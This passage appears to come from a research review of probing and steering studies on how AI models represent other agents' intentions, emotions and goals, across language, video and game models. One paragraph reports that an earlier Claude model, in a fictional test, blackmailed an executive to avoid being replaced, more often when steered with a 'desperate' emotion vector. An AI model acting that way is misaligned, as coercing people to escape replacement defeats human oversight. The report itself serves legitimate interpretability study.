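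The prompts came from six datasets, including trivia questions and personal problems, so a probe could do well just by recognising the topic. To control for this, the researchers also measured how well the probes separated high-scoring prompts from low-scoring ones within each dataset. On average, a probe on the 70-billion-parameter model ranked a high-scoring prompt above a low-scoring one more than 81% of the time.

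Using the probe directions to steer the model towards assuming that the user wanted validation or emotional support generally made its replies more validating, while steering it towards assuming that the user wanted information or practical help made them less so. This is some evidence that the assumptions help produce the flattery. Steering directly with probes for flattering behaviour also worked, but lowered a general measure of answer quality by more than 50% in the worst cases, compared with about 10% for the assumption probes. Contrary to expectation, steering the model towards assuming that the user wanted objectivity made the replies vaguer.

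The labels are a language model's judgments of what each user wanted, and the best models' scores agreed only moderately with people's. The probes may therefore help reveal what a model assumes, but they are less informative about whether it has understood the user.

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) avoided this problem by building the intention into each message. Someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and an opening clause indicates whether they want recognition or criticism. The rest of the message is identical in both versions. Kwon trained probes on the activations just before the reply and tested them on phrasings not used in training.

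The probe's accuracy on Qwen2.5-3B rose from 74% at layer 6 to 100% at layer 24, while a classifier based on word counts scored 48%, about chance level. Probes on five other chat models also reached 100%, and those on two models without instruction training reached 99%. In a harder version, the sender's wish was not stated, but the object was either a birthday present for the sender's mother or a piece for a portfolio. The probes still scored 87% to 95%, though the word-count classifier also rose to 65%.

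Just before the reply, the probe could be detecting the planned reply instead of the sender's intention, because what the sender wants is closely related to what the model should write. The replies are evidence against this. Qwen2.5-3B offered unwanted feedback to about a third of the people who wanted recognition, even though the probe classified their intentions perfectly. Three of the six models often made this mistake.

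The evidence that the models use the intention is weaker. Kwon first tried steering with the average difference between the two kinds of message at layer 24, but this did not work. After searching over layers, Kwon found that adding a probe direction at layer 30 reduced unwanted feedback from 35% of replies to 2%. But in a related comparison, the best of 48 random directions did almost as well as the learned one. Kwon steered 24 messages towards each intention and counted how many more received feedback when steered towards criticism. The difference was 14 for the learned direction and 13 for the best random one.

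The same steering also cut feedback to people who had asked for it, from 77% to 7% in Qwen2.5-3B. It may have replaced one represented intention with the other, or suppressed feedback in general. Kwon favours the first because the steering direction is nearly at right angles to one fitted to feedback itself. A more direct check would be to steer the model and then ask it what the sender wanted.

Kwon also used probes to predict whether someone describing a difficulty wanted sympathy or a solution. The probes were correct 71% to 86% of the time, compared with 57% for word counts, but steering with the learned direction worked no better than steering with random directions.

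Both studies examine what a single user wants from the reply. Neither tests whether a model can distinguish two people's intentions, or whether it represents a goal that extends beyond the conversation.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Research on emotions provides better evidence about whose state a variable describes. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of Anthropic's leading models. They chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics. In each story, a character felt the emotion, but the model could not use the emotion word or a direct synonym.

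The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream from the 50th token of each story onwards. They then averaged over all the stories for an emotion *e* to get *m_e*, and calculated

d = m_e − m̄

v_e = d − UUᵀd

where *m̄* is the average over all the emotions and the columns of *U* are the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text. The first step removes what the stories have in common, and the second removes variation that probably has nothing to do with emotion. The result, *v_e*, is the *emotion vector*. Most of the experiments used a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.

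These vectors affect the model's behaviour. When the model chose between pairs of activities, adding the "blissful" vector to the words for an activity raised that activity's Elo rating by an average of 212 points. With that increase, an activity previously chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time. In a fictional scenario, an earlier version of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 22% of runs without steering, 72% with the "desperate" vector added, and none with it subtracted.

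Neither experiment shows whose emotion the vectors represent. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and wants more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams raised the reading of the "terrified" vector in later layers, even when measured on the user's own words. The user isn't terrified, so the vector cannot be tracking only the speaker's feelings.

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors represent whichever emotion is most relevant to the text at that point and to what comes next. On prompts where the user's emotion should differ from that of the reply, they compared readings at the end of the user's message with readings just before the reply. The two sets of readings were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11). Readings just before the reply predicted its emotional tone better (r = 0.87) than readings at the end of the user's message did (r =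 0.59).

### Present speaker and other speaker

To find out whether the model represents emotions by person or by role, the researchers generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, choosing each speaker's emotion at random. They computed vectors for each speaker's emotion, separately from the human's turns and from the assistant's turns. This gives four kinds of vector:

| Whose emotion | During the human's turns | During the assistant's turns |
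|---|---|---|
| Human's | present speaker | other speaker |
| Assistant's | other speaker | present speaker |

The vectors were similar along the diagonals. The human's anger during the human's turns had nearly the same direction as the assistant's anger during the assistant's turns, and the two "other speaker" vectors also resembled each other. The directions for the present speaker and the other speaker were nearly orthogonal. If the model had a direction specific to the human's anger, the two vectors in the top row would have been similar.

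The pattern held when the speakers were "Person 1" and "Person 2" instead of the human and the assistant. The model therefore reuses these directions for different pairs of speakers, much as Othello-GPT uses "mine" and "yours" for both players. The "other speaker" vectors also seem to contain some information about how the current speaker might react to the other person's emotion.

Suppose Noor is angry throughout a conversation with Ben. The model represents her anger along one direction when she is speaking and along another when he is. To follow her through the conversation, it has to combine these directions with whose turn it is. Let *p* be the present speaker's emotion and *o* the other speaker's, with +1 for angry and −1 for calm. Let *t* be +1 on Noor's turns and −1 on Ben's. Noor's emotion is then

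n = ½(1 + t)p + ½(1 − t)o

A linear probe cannot compute Noor's emotion from *p*, *o* and *t*, because the formula multiplies them together, but it can give the right answer for seven of the eight possible combinations. If these are equally common, the probe could be 87.5% accurate even if the model represents emotions only by role. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model has a variable tied to Noor.

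A conversation between three people would be a harder test. While one person speaks, a single "other speaker" direction cannot distinguish between the emotions of the other two, so the model would need another way to tell them apart.

The model tracks which emotion belongs to whom. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 texts in which two people feel different emotions, followed by a sentence that mentions both people again. When a word such as "her" referred back to one of them, the reading for that person's emotion was low in the early layers and rose in later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low.

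This looks like the retrieval of a character's drink in the lookback experiments, although Sofroniew and colleagues did not trace the mechanism in the same detail. The emotion vector is the same for everyone, so it fails the test of being tied to one individual. The link to a particular person comes from how the model finds the right emotion when the text mentions that person again.

### The search for a lasting emotional state

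The model would not need to retrieve Noor's emotion if it represented that emotion continuously. Sofroniew and colleagues searched for such a representation using dialogues whose introductions gave a character one of 15 emotions. The character expressed the emotion in some dialogues and hid it in others. In the rest, the emotion was unrelated to the conversation. The researchers trained a single linear classifier on activations from that character's turns and tested it on held-out dialogues.

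| Dialogue | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The character expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| The character hides it | 76.0% |
| The character discusses a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| The character writes a story | 76.0% |
| The character discusses other people | 82.6% |

The classifier did well in every condition compared with the 6.7% expected from guessing. But it did not generalise to natural documents, where its readings were very low and the passages with the highest readings had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers concluded that the classifier may have learned quirks of the generated dialogues rather than a lasting emotional state.

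The accuracy figures also suggest that the classifier may be relying on clues that the language model left in the wording when it wrote the dialogues. An emotion detector should work best when the character expresses the emotion, but this one did better in three of the other conditions. A model writing a secretly jealous character may leave such clues, and the held-out dialogues would contain the same kinds. Training the classifier on four conditions and testing it on the fifth would reduce this problem.

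Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that if the model has a lasting state for each character, it may represent that state nonlinearly, or hold it implicitly in keys and values until attention retrieves it. A linear probe might also succeed with different labels, as one did for the discs in Othello-GPT.

It may seem odd that a probe on the residual stream could miss something stored in keys and values. In a standard transformer, these come directly from the residual stream at the same position:

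k = W_K x,  v = W_V x

where *x* is the residual stream after rescaling and *W_K* and *W_V* are learned matrices. The keys and values therefore contain no information that is absent from the residual stream at that position. The difference is in which positions hold the information. If the model leaves Noor's anger at the words where it first inferred it, a probe that looks for it throughout her turns will miss it.

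The failed search is weak evidence against a lasting state. It tested for a linear representation that is present throughout a character's turns, and Sofroniew and colleagues accept that their methods could have missed one. The result also does not show that the model loses the information about how someone feels, because a model that retrieves Noor's anger whenever it is relevant could predict her behaviour as consistently as one that represents it continuously.

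The comparison of speakers' turns is better evidence that the model represents emotions by role, because the two possibilities predicted different results and only one prediction was correct. But it compares average directions, so it could miss a smaller signal specific to one person.

An intervention could test whether a language model retrieves a character's emotion from the earlier words that describe it. A researcher would take a story that describes Noor as angry near the beginning and replace the keys and values at those words with ones from a version in which she is cheerful. If the model retrieves her emotion from those words, it should now predict cheerful behaviour from her later in the story. If it still predicts angry behaviour, it must have stored her anger somewhere else as well.

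## Characters and opponents in video models

A video model has to match a character from one frame to the next before it can represent anything else about them, whereas a language model can use the character's name to keep track of them.

Suppose a video shows Noor and Ben, in identical uniforms, passing each other behind a counter. A model could track a patch of pixels, such as the badge on Noor's apron. It could also track Noor as a single figure that persists after she passes Ben or steps out of shot. Or it could represent her as an agent who is going to the fridge because she wants milk and thinks there is some in it. All three help predict the next frame, but a model could track patches and figures perfectly without representing a belief or a goal.

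### Telling look-alikes apart

Video diffusion models learn by repairing damaged clips. Training mixes a clean clip *X₀* with random noise *ε*:

X_τ = √α_τ X₀ + √(1 − α_τ) ε

The number *α_τ* falls as the noise level *τ* rises, so the clip is slightly grainy at low levels and almost pure static at high ones. The network receives *X_τ* and predicts the noise *ε*. When it generates a clip, it removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

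In *Video Diffusion Models Excel at Tracking Similar-Looking Objects Without Supervision*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a video diffusion model's activations to track objects. They added noise to an existing clip, ran the model once and recorded its activations for every frame. The tracker starts with an outline of each object in the first frame. For each pixel in a later frame, it finds the nearby pixels in earlier frames with the most similar activations and copies their labels. This tracking method involves no training, so no probe could learn the task by itself.

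The cleanest test used 30 computer-generated clips of two identical balls moving independently. Most earlier trackers scored about 50% for overlap with the right ball, no better than guessing, while the new tracker scored 87.2%. It did best on the balls at a very high noise level, where features from an image model, which processes each frame separately, were almost useless. The video model's activations also differed clearly between two similar deer that swap places in another clip.

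Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the network's task changes with the noise level. When noise hides the details, the network can still reduce its error by predicting roughly where things are and how they move. At low noise levels, most of what remains to be predicted is appearance.

The scores below average the overlap with the right object and the accuracy of its outline.

| Test | SFC, an earlier tracker | Best earlier tracker | New tracker |
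|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary videos (DAVIS) | 71.2 | 75.7 | 77.6 |
| Real objects that look alike | 55.5 | 60.7 | 66.0 |
| Identical balls | 47.7 | 68.6 | 90.2 |

The paper's headline gains of up to 6 points on ordinary videos and up to 10 on look-alikes are relative to SFC. Compared with the best earlier tracker, the gains are 1.9 and 5.3 points. The new tracker also combines the video model's features with an image model's. The video features alone scored only 66.3 on ordinary videos, but on the identical balls they worked best without the image features.

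It is less clear that the network represents each ball as an individual. The balls differ only in where they are and how they move, so the features might encode "the thing moving left" rather than "this ball". If two balls traded directions halfway through a clip, features that follow motion would switch from one ball to the other. The network also processes up to 16 frames at once, with access to later frames as well as earlier ones, so it doesn't need to remember which ball is which within a clip.

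### Matching points between frames

*Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers* (Nam, Son and colleagues, 2025) examines how video transformers connect one frame with another. The researchers compared the query at a point in the first frame with the keys at every position in a later frame, and treated the best match as the model's estimate of where the point had gone. They checked these estimates against a separate tracking program on 100 clips the model had generated.

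Queries and keys gave better matches than the activations after each attention layer. Matching was strongest in a few layers, and the 20 best combinations of layer and denoising step, out of 30 layers and 50 steps, all came from the same layer. In language models, a query matches the key beside a drink or a name, whereas in the video model it matches the key for the same point on a moving object.

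The model also seems to use these matches. Nam and colleagues disturbed the attention between frames in the most important layers, which made the video worse, and then steered generation away from the disturbed result. People judged the resulting videos to have more consistent motion.

In this study, matching improved as the model removed noise, then declined slightly near the end, whereas Zhang and colleagues got their best results on look-alikes at high noise. The two findings are compatible because fine detail helps a model locate a point precisely on most objects but can't distinguish identical balls. The networks also differ in design.

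*Probing and Leveraging Video Diffusion Transformer Features for Robust Point Tracking* (Son, An and colleagues, 2025) compared many image and video models on the same kind of task, again without training them to track. The score was the share of points a model placed correctly, averaged over five error limits from 1 to 16 pixels. CogVideoX-5B, a video diffusion transformer, scored highest on a standard test, at 49.7%. V-JEPA 2, a video model that predicts hidden parts of a clip without generating pictures, scored 40.1%.

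On a harder set of videos, CogVideoX-5B scored 47.5% for points that never disappeared and 25.0% for points that often disappeared and came back. The second kind may also be harder for other reasons, such as faster movement. Still, matching visible patches well clearly does not guarantee that a model can find a figure again after it disappears.

### Figures that leave the frame

*MBench* (2026), which measures memory in video models, uses a more direct test. The camera moves until a figure is out of view, stays there, and then retraces its path. The model has to generate everything the camera would show, including the figure's return.

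*WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether video models bring back the same person after the camera turns away and returns. A face-recognition network compares each person's face after the return with their face at the start. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and a return with no usable view of the person counts as 0. Nine models scored between 0.019 and 0.828, so some almost never brought back a recognisable person and one usually did. When the camera turned away and back three times, the average score fell by 0.217 between the first return and the third. Each new stretch of video builds on the last, so small errors in a face accumulate.

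One experiment varied how much of its own earlier video the model LingBot-World-v2 could access. The results give a clue to where the model stores a person's appearance.

| Earlier video available | Face identity score |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.534 |
| Recent video only | 0.392 |
| Recent video, plus earlier parts showing the same view | 0.547 |

When the model could use only recent video, returning people became less recognisable. Restoring the relevant earlier parts fully reversed this. The model therefore seems to look up a person's face in the earlier frames, much as a language model looks up Noor's drink in the earlier text, instead of carrying a full description of the person forward.

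*More Memory, Better Videos?* (2026) measures a returning character's identity by comparing the character's appearances directly, because a judge who checks only against a written description cannot tell the character from a stranger who fits it. The study includes 61 cases in which a character returns after a long absence looking different. These cases are the most informative, because a model that merely copies the old picture will fail them.

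Video models often fail to update characters while they are off camera. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt in which a cat jumps onto a bed and the camera turns away and comes back. The cat should now be on the bed, but models often leave it on the floor. Across 9,600 videos from 23 models, returning figures tended to reappear as they were when the camera turned away. Larger models did not reliably do better. In one family, the score for the returning figure's state fell slightly, from 0.66 to 0.62, as model size increased from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters.

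Low scores on such tests can be misleading. In Zhou and colleagues' study, HY-WorldPlay preserved faces better than any other model but scored only 0.294 out of 1 for events that continue off screen, compared with 0.808 for the top scorer. However, a video scored zero if the event never visibly began, and HY-WorldPlay began only 31.7% of events. Dividing 0.294 by 0.317 gives about 93% correct on the events it did begin, so its main problem was starting events. High scores can also be misleading. *MemoBench* (2026) found that some models appeared consistent because they barely moved the camera. No model in that study scored above 0.6 for making objects reappear.

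Even if a model put the cat on the bed every time, that would not show that it represents the cat as an agent. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) includes similar tests with pouring water and melting ice, which should also continue while the camera points elsewhere. Off-screen progress shows that a model tracks a process, but that process need not be an animal carrying out a plan.

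Some designers have responded by adding an explicit record of the scene. *LiveWorld* (2026) updates the unseen parts of a scene separately from drawing the visible ones. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable World Model*, store each character's identity, position and health in an ordinary program and use a video model only to draw the result. They argue that ordinary video models may represent characters only implicitly. Programmers created the separate, editable entry for each character in their system, so it isn't evidence that video models learn such entries by themselves.

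### Surprise at impossible events

Prediction error offers another way to find out what a video model expects. V-JEPA models have an encoder that converts video into vectors and a predictor that estimates the vectors for hidden parts of a clip. For a pair of clips that differ in one event, researchers compare how far the predictions are from what actually follows:

S = E(impossible) − E(possible)

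They call the error "surprise". It should be larger in a clip where a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out than in one where the ball reappears, so *S* should be positive.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) found that V-JEPA picked the impossible clip in 98%, 66% and 62% of pairs on three sets of tests, where guessing gives 50%. These are best-case scores, because for each property the researchers used the length of preceding video that gave the best result. A model that predicts pixels instead of vectors did little better than an untrained network.

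V-JEPA did best on tests of whether objects continue to exist. A version of the model averaged 85.7% on this property in one set of tests, compared with 51.4% for untrained networks. In another set, it did not significantly outperform untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other.

A larger error for the impossible clip does not show that the impossible event caused it. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked when and where each violation becomes visible and measured the error there. For one model, trained on video from cameras worn by young children, they compared this local measure with the usual average over the whole clip:

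| Which measure was right | Pairs of clips |
|---|---|
| Both | 47 |
| Local only | 24 |
| Whole clip only | 19 |
| Neither | 60 |

The measures disagreed on 43 of the 150 pairs (28.7%). In 19 of those, the model got the right answer because of errors somewhere other than the violation. The model was early in training and poor overall, so the figure should not be applied to stronger models. On tests of whether objects move continuously, a much larger V-JEPA model scored about 68% with the usual measure and 73% with the local one.

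These tests concern balls and blocks. Infant researchers use the same method to study expectations about goals, but the V-JEPA results so far show no expectation about why a figure moves.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Learned simulators of games are a more promising place to look for an agent, because some games have an opponent. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two of them, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each frame into 16 symbols and predicts the next ones with a transformer, while DIAMOND is a diffusion model. Breakout has no opponent. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and Zhang probed for the height of the opponent's paddle, among other variables.

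The probes are scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. Linear probes for the ball in Pong reached 0.97 on IRIS and 0.98 on DIAMOND. Zhang plots the scores for the opponent's paddle across layers but states no number.

The results for Breakout suggest caution even if that score is high.

| Linear probe on | Ball, horizontal position | Player's paddle |
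|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | 0.9989 |
| An untrained model | −1.21 | −1.14 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.9994 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 1.0000 |

A probe can read the position of the player's paddle almost perfectly from raw pixels, so finding it inside the models is very weak evidence about what they have learned. A probe could probably read the position of the opponent's paddle in Pong from raw pixels just as easily, since that paddle is also a bar that slides along a fixed line.

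The untrained baseline may be too weak to show how much training contributed. Its score for the paddle is −1.14, even though the paddle is obvious in the pixels and an untrained network should not destroy all trace of it. A probe that does much worse than guessing the average has usually overfitted its training examples. This problem may also affect the result for the ball, which looks like a better case because only the trained models yield its position.

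Zhang then shifted the activations of IRIS along the probe directions. Larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97, and Zhang concludes that the model uses these variables. That conclusion is too strong, because pushing a network further from its normal state in almost any direction should change its output more. To support it, Zhang would need to show that shifting the activations toward a ball position further left makes the model draw the ball further left.

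The reported interventions are also on Breakout, which has no opponent, so there is no evidence yet that either model uses a variable for the opponent's paddle. Even if one did, the variable would represent only where the paddle is, not why the opponent moves it. The opponent in Pong is a simple routine that mostly follows the ball. A better experiment would change the model's representation of the ball's height and leave its representation of the opponent's paddle unchanged. If the model then predicted that the paddle would move towards the new height, it would have learned the rule behind the opponent's behaviour.

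### Beliefs in grid worlds

Some researchers have probed for characters' beliefs in models that accept video, but these are language models that take video as an added input and produce text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, gave LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL short videos of two characters moving between three rooms on a grid. A character has a true belief if the door is open, but may end up with a false one if the door is closed and they miss what happens outside.

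The researchers trained a linear probe on every attention head to classify whether a statement was correct from the character's point of view. Probes on many heads from the middle layers onwards did this well. But a written description of the events accompanied the video, so the belief may have come from the description. The models' answers support this suspicion, especially those they gave with only the video. Each table cell gives accuracy before and after steering the model with the probe directions.

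| Model and input | True belief | False belief | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, video and text | 53.2% → 63.8% | 42.8% → 51.6% | 0.8% → 22.0% |
| LLaVA, video only | 50.8% → 54.4% | 48.2% → 51.2% | 0.4% → 16.4% |
| Qwen, video and text | 26.6% → 60.4% | 97.0% → 97.4% | 23.6% → 31.2% |
| Qwen, video only | 52.2% → 53.8% | 48.6% → 52.2% | 5.2% → 18.6% |

With video alone, both models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. People answered both the open-door and closed-door versions correctly 84.6% of the time. The models got both right far less often than the 25% expected from guessing, which means they usually gave the same answer to both versions. Steering raised these scores but left them below 25%, so it may mainly have made the models' answers more varied.

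One row of the table cannot be correct as published. If Qwen got 60.4% of the true-belief versions and 97.4% of the false-belief versions right, it must have got both right in at least 57.8% of pairs, but the paper reports 31.2%. A true-belief score of 33.8% would fit exactly, and the paper lists 33.8 as the gain beside the 60.4% score. The steering probably helped Qwen much less than reported.

### Social scenes

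Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, tested whether video models represent social scenes as similar when people judge them to be similar. They showed 245 people sets of three clips, each with two people interacting, and asked which clip was the odd one out. They used the 49,484 answers to measure how similar any two clips seemed to people, then compared this with the similarity of the models' activations.

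| Source of the similarities | Variation in human judgements explained |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 8.6% |
| Best video model (X3D-M) | 12.4% |
| One-sentence captions, through a text model | 13.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 after training on human judgements | 17.2% |
| Limit set by disagreement between people | 21.3% |

One-sentence captions of the clips matched people's judgements better than any video model did before the extra training, though the best video model came close. The captions contain words such as "comforting" or "arguing", which are already interpretations of the scene.

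The extra training changed less than 2% of the parameters and also helped with very different videos, in which two geometric shapes move as if helping or hindering each other. A probe for how the shapes were interacting scored 55% on the original V-JEPA 2.1 and 81% on the retrained version, which is close to the level at which people agree with each other. Garcia and Isik conclude that the original models already contained much of the necessary information. That is plausible given how few parameters changed, but the retraining could also have created some of the information the probe found.

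A model can agree well with people about social scenes without representing beliefs or goals. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) found that simple information about the position of bodies in space supports many human judgements of social scenes, and that models which represent this information more explicitly agree better with people. For example, an observer can tell that two people who stand close and face each other are probably talking without knowing what either of them wants.

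*WorldExam* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether the figures in generated video react to each other. In one task, a model receives a picture with other people or animals in a character's path and an instruction to move the character forward. The instruction doesn't specify what the others should do, and the researchers check whether these figures step aside, stop or change direction. Models that take keyboard-like commands moved the character accurately, but the other figures often didn't respond. Models that take written instructions did better at interactions. The test measures behaviour, so a model could pass it by learning that nearby bodies tend to move apart.

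Researchers have used the activations of models trained only on video to follow a figure and to distinguish it from a look-alike, but none of these studies has used them to determine what a figure has seen, believes or wants.

Yang and colleagues' task could be adapted to look for this. In the adapted version, Noor walks towards two bystanders who have their backs to her, but one glanced round at her a moment earlier. Their positions and postures are now the same, so if the model predicts that only the one who glanced will step aside, it must be using what that bystander saw. Researchers could then search the activations for that information and test whether copying it to the other bystander makes the model predict that both will move.

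## Telling another agent's goal from its likely path

Suppose Noor's café has two fridges, with the milk in the left one. When she sets off towards that fridge, a probe on a video model correctly predicts that she will stop there. The probe may be reading her goal of getting milk, but it could also be reading her habit of using that fridge, or her speed and direction, which are enough to follow a figure from frame to frame.

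These explanations lead to different predictions if Ben moves the milk to the right fridge while Noor watches. We would now expect her to go right based on her goal, but left based on her habit. Her direction can't help us predict where she will go until she starts walking.

Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, use a formula that shows how a goal produces a path. A figure in state *s* takes action *a* with probability

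π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

Here *Q(s, a)* is minus the total cost of reaching the goal if the figure starts with action *a*, and *β* measures how efficiently the figure moves. The goal affects the path only through *Q*, which also depends on the layout, so moving a wall can change the path without changing the goal.

The formula also explains why the two are hard to tell apart in ordinary data. Say a ball lies to the left and a bear to the right, each step costs 1, and the figure can only step left or right. A first step away from its goal adds 2 to the total cost, one for that step and one for the step back. With *β* = 1, a figure that wants the ball is then e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to step left as one that wants the bear. After two steps left, the ratio is about 55. The direction of movement soon predicts the goal very well, so a probe trained on such data can succeed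 by reading either one.

Evidence from before the figure moves is more useful. The model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also learns which objects each figure prefers. If it starts with a uniform prior over how often a figure chooses the ball over the bear, and the figure then chooses the ball all eight times, a simple version of the calculation gives a probability of 9/10 that the figure will choose the ball next time, wherever the ball is.

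### Swapping the objects

In a 1998 study, the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed infants aged five and nine months a hand reaching repeatedly for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. The toys then changed places. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left again, now for the bear, than when it reached right for the ball, which suggests that they expected it to reach for the same toy rather than the same place.

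*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) adapted the design for neural networks, using simple shapes that move around a grid. In eight clips, a figure goes to the same one of two objects, which stays in roughly the same place. The objects then swap places, and the network processes two endings, in which the figure goes either to its usual object in the new place or to the usual place, where the other object now is. The network passes if its largest prediction error is smaller for the first ending, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

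The networks trained on about 28,000 episodes, none of which required quite this combination of skills. In some episodes, a figure crossed the grid to reach a single object. In others, it chose between two objects right beside it.

A video predictor scored 47.6%. It usually predicted that the figure would go to the closer object, regardless of what the figure had chosen before. A simpler network that predicted the figure's actions scored only 26.3%. A score so far below 50% means the network had learned a preference for the old location. A probe for the figure's destination could have worked perfectly on such a network during the first eight clips, and a researcher might have concluded that the network represented the figure's goal.

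Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed 11-month-olds videos from the same benchmark. Like Woodward's infants, they looked longer when the figure went to the new object in the old place. The effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.040 for 24 infants and p = 0.049 in a repeat with 48), but it agrees with earlier studies.

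A later network did much better than the original ones. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers*, Hein and Diepold (2023) trained a transformer to predict both the next frame and the figure's next position. They also compared it with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, which has explicit variables for goals and preferences and receives a symbolic description of the scene instead of video.

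| Model | Objects swap | A new figure appears | Figure takes an efficient route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action predictor, simple | 26.3% | 48.7% | 96.0% |
| Action predictor, recurrent | 48.3% | 48.2% | 95.3% |
| Video predictor, recurrent | 47.6% | 50.3% | 99.5% |
| Video transformer | 82.1% | 49.1% | 98.3% |
| Explicit Bayesian model | 99.7% | 99.2% | 95.8% |

The last column shows that good path prediction reveals little about goals. Every network predicted efficient routes almost perfectly, including the ones that failed when the objects swapped places.

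The transformer's 82.1% result is evidence against the simplest path explanation, since a network that had learned only a usual place or direction would fail. To find out what the network relied on, Hein and Diepold removed small parts of the earlier clips one at a time. In 52.6% of cases, the most influential part came from a clip's last two frames, when the figure reaches its object. The network also did about as well with one earlier clip as with eight. It may therefore have learned little more than that a figure returns to the object it last touched.

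The transformer also did not tie the preference to one figure. In the second test, the network should be less surprised when a new figure chooses the other object than when the familiar figure does, because the new figure's preference is unknown. The transformer scored 49.1%, and in 27.9% of cases it drew the familiar figure where the new one should have been. Little in its training required it to tell the figures apart, because whenever a second figure appeared, both approached the same single object. Infants did not pass this test either, but the new figure appeared in only one of the two endings and may have attracted their attention just because it was new.

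Hein and Diepold also trained linear probes to read the positions of the figure, its goal, and the keys and locks that appear in some episodes. The probes' errors generally decreased in deeper layers, and they concluded that the network implicitly tracks agents and goals. However, they ran the probes on episodes like those in training, which usually had only one object to head for, so a probe could find the goal by finding the object. The videos with swapped objects would be a much better test, because they show two objects and only one is the goal.

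Other results suggest that the transformer does not connect a goal with the steps needed to reach it. In some episodes, a figure has to fetch a key to remove a barrier around its object. The transformer scored 92.6% on whether the figure would fetch the key only when necessary, yet it often predicted that the barrier would vanish without the key. In 47% of cases, it gave the key's position some weight as the figure's next step, even though the key was usually far away. In training, the key had always been right beside the figure.

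Other networks have improved on the original scores. In *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2023) combined a transformer with a network that represents the scene as a graph. Their model set new records on three of the benchmark's five tasks, and they report that it does link preferences to specific figures.

Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024), in *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, trained another transformer to predict video frames, and it also did much better than the original networks when the objects swapped places. They added a control that the original benchmark lacked. A shape reaches the same object eight times. In some videos it moves by itself, and in others a rotating spinner knocks it there. After the swap, only the self-propelled shape should go to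 the old object in its new place. A network that had only learned to associate a shape with an object would predict the same thing for both. The transformer did poorly on the new tasks overall, so its success with swapped objects did not extend to a broader understanding of the figures.

### Agents that share out landmarks

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, probed directly for other agents' goals. They studied three networks that each learn to control an agent by trial and error. The agents have to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. Predicting where the others will go is useful because if two agents pick the same landmark, another landmark is left uncovered.

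After training, the researchers recorded the networks' activations over 4,000 episodes of 25 steps. For each step, they trained a linear decoder on one agent's activations to predict which landmark another agent would be covering at the end of the episode. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

The decoder was right 50% to 70% of the time when it read the first of the network's two hidden layers. Its accuracy was above chance at the first step and rose during the episode. Accuracy was lower when it read the network's raw input or the second hidden layer, which presumably has more to do with choosing an action. The decoder did little better than guessing when it read the network's output. Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the agents model each other's intentions.

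The decoder cannot have been using the other agents' speed or direction, because the networks never receive them. Each network's input contains its own agent's position and velocity, and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents. The networks also have no memory, so they cannot work out how the other agents have moved.

The agent's position alone could explain these results. An agent near a landmark is likely to end up there, even at the first step, and position predicts the destination better as the agent gets closer. This could also explain why decoding from the hidden layer worked better than decoding from the raw input. Finding the nearest landmark requires distances, which a linear decoder cannot compute from coordinates but a hidden layer can approximate. Comparing the hidden layer with a decoder given the distances directly would show whether the layer contains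 any information about the goal beyond those distances.

Information about the network's own target would also help the decoder. If the three agents always went to different landmarks, the decoder could rule out the network's own target, guess between the other two, and be right 50% of the time. The agents often failed to cover all three landmarks, so the real benefit is smaller, but it could explain some of the gap between 33% and the lower scores.

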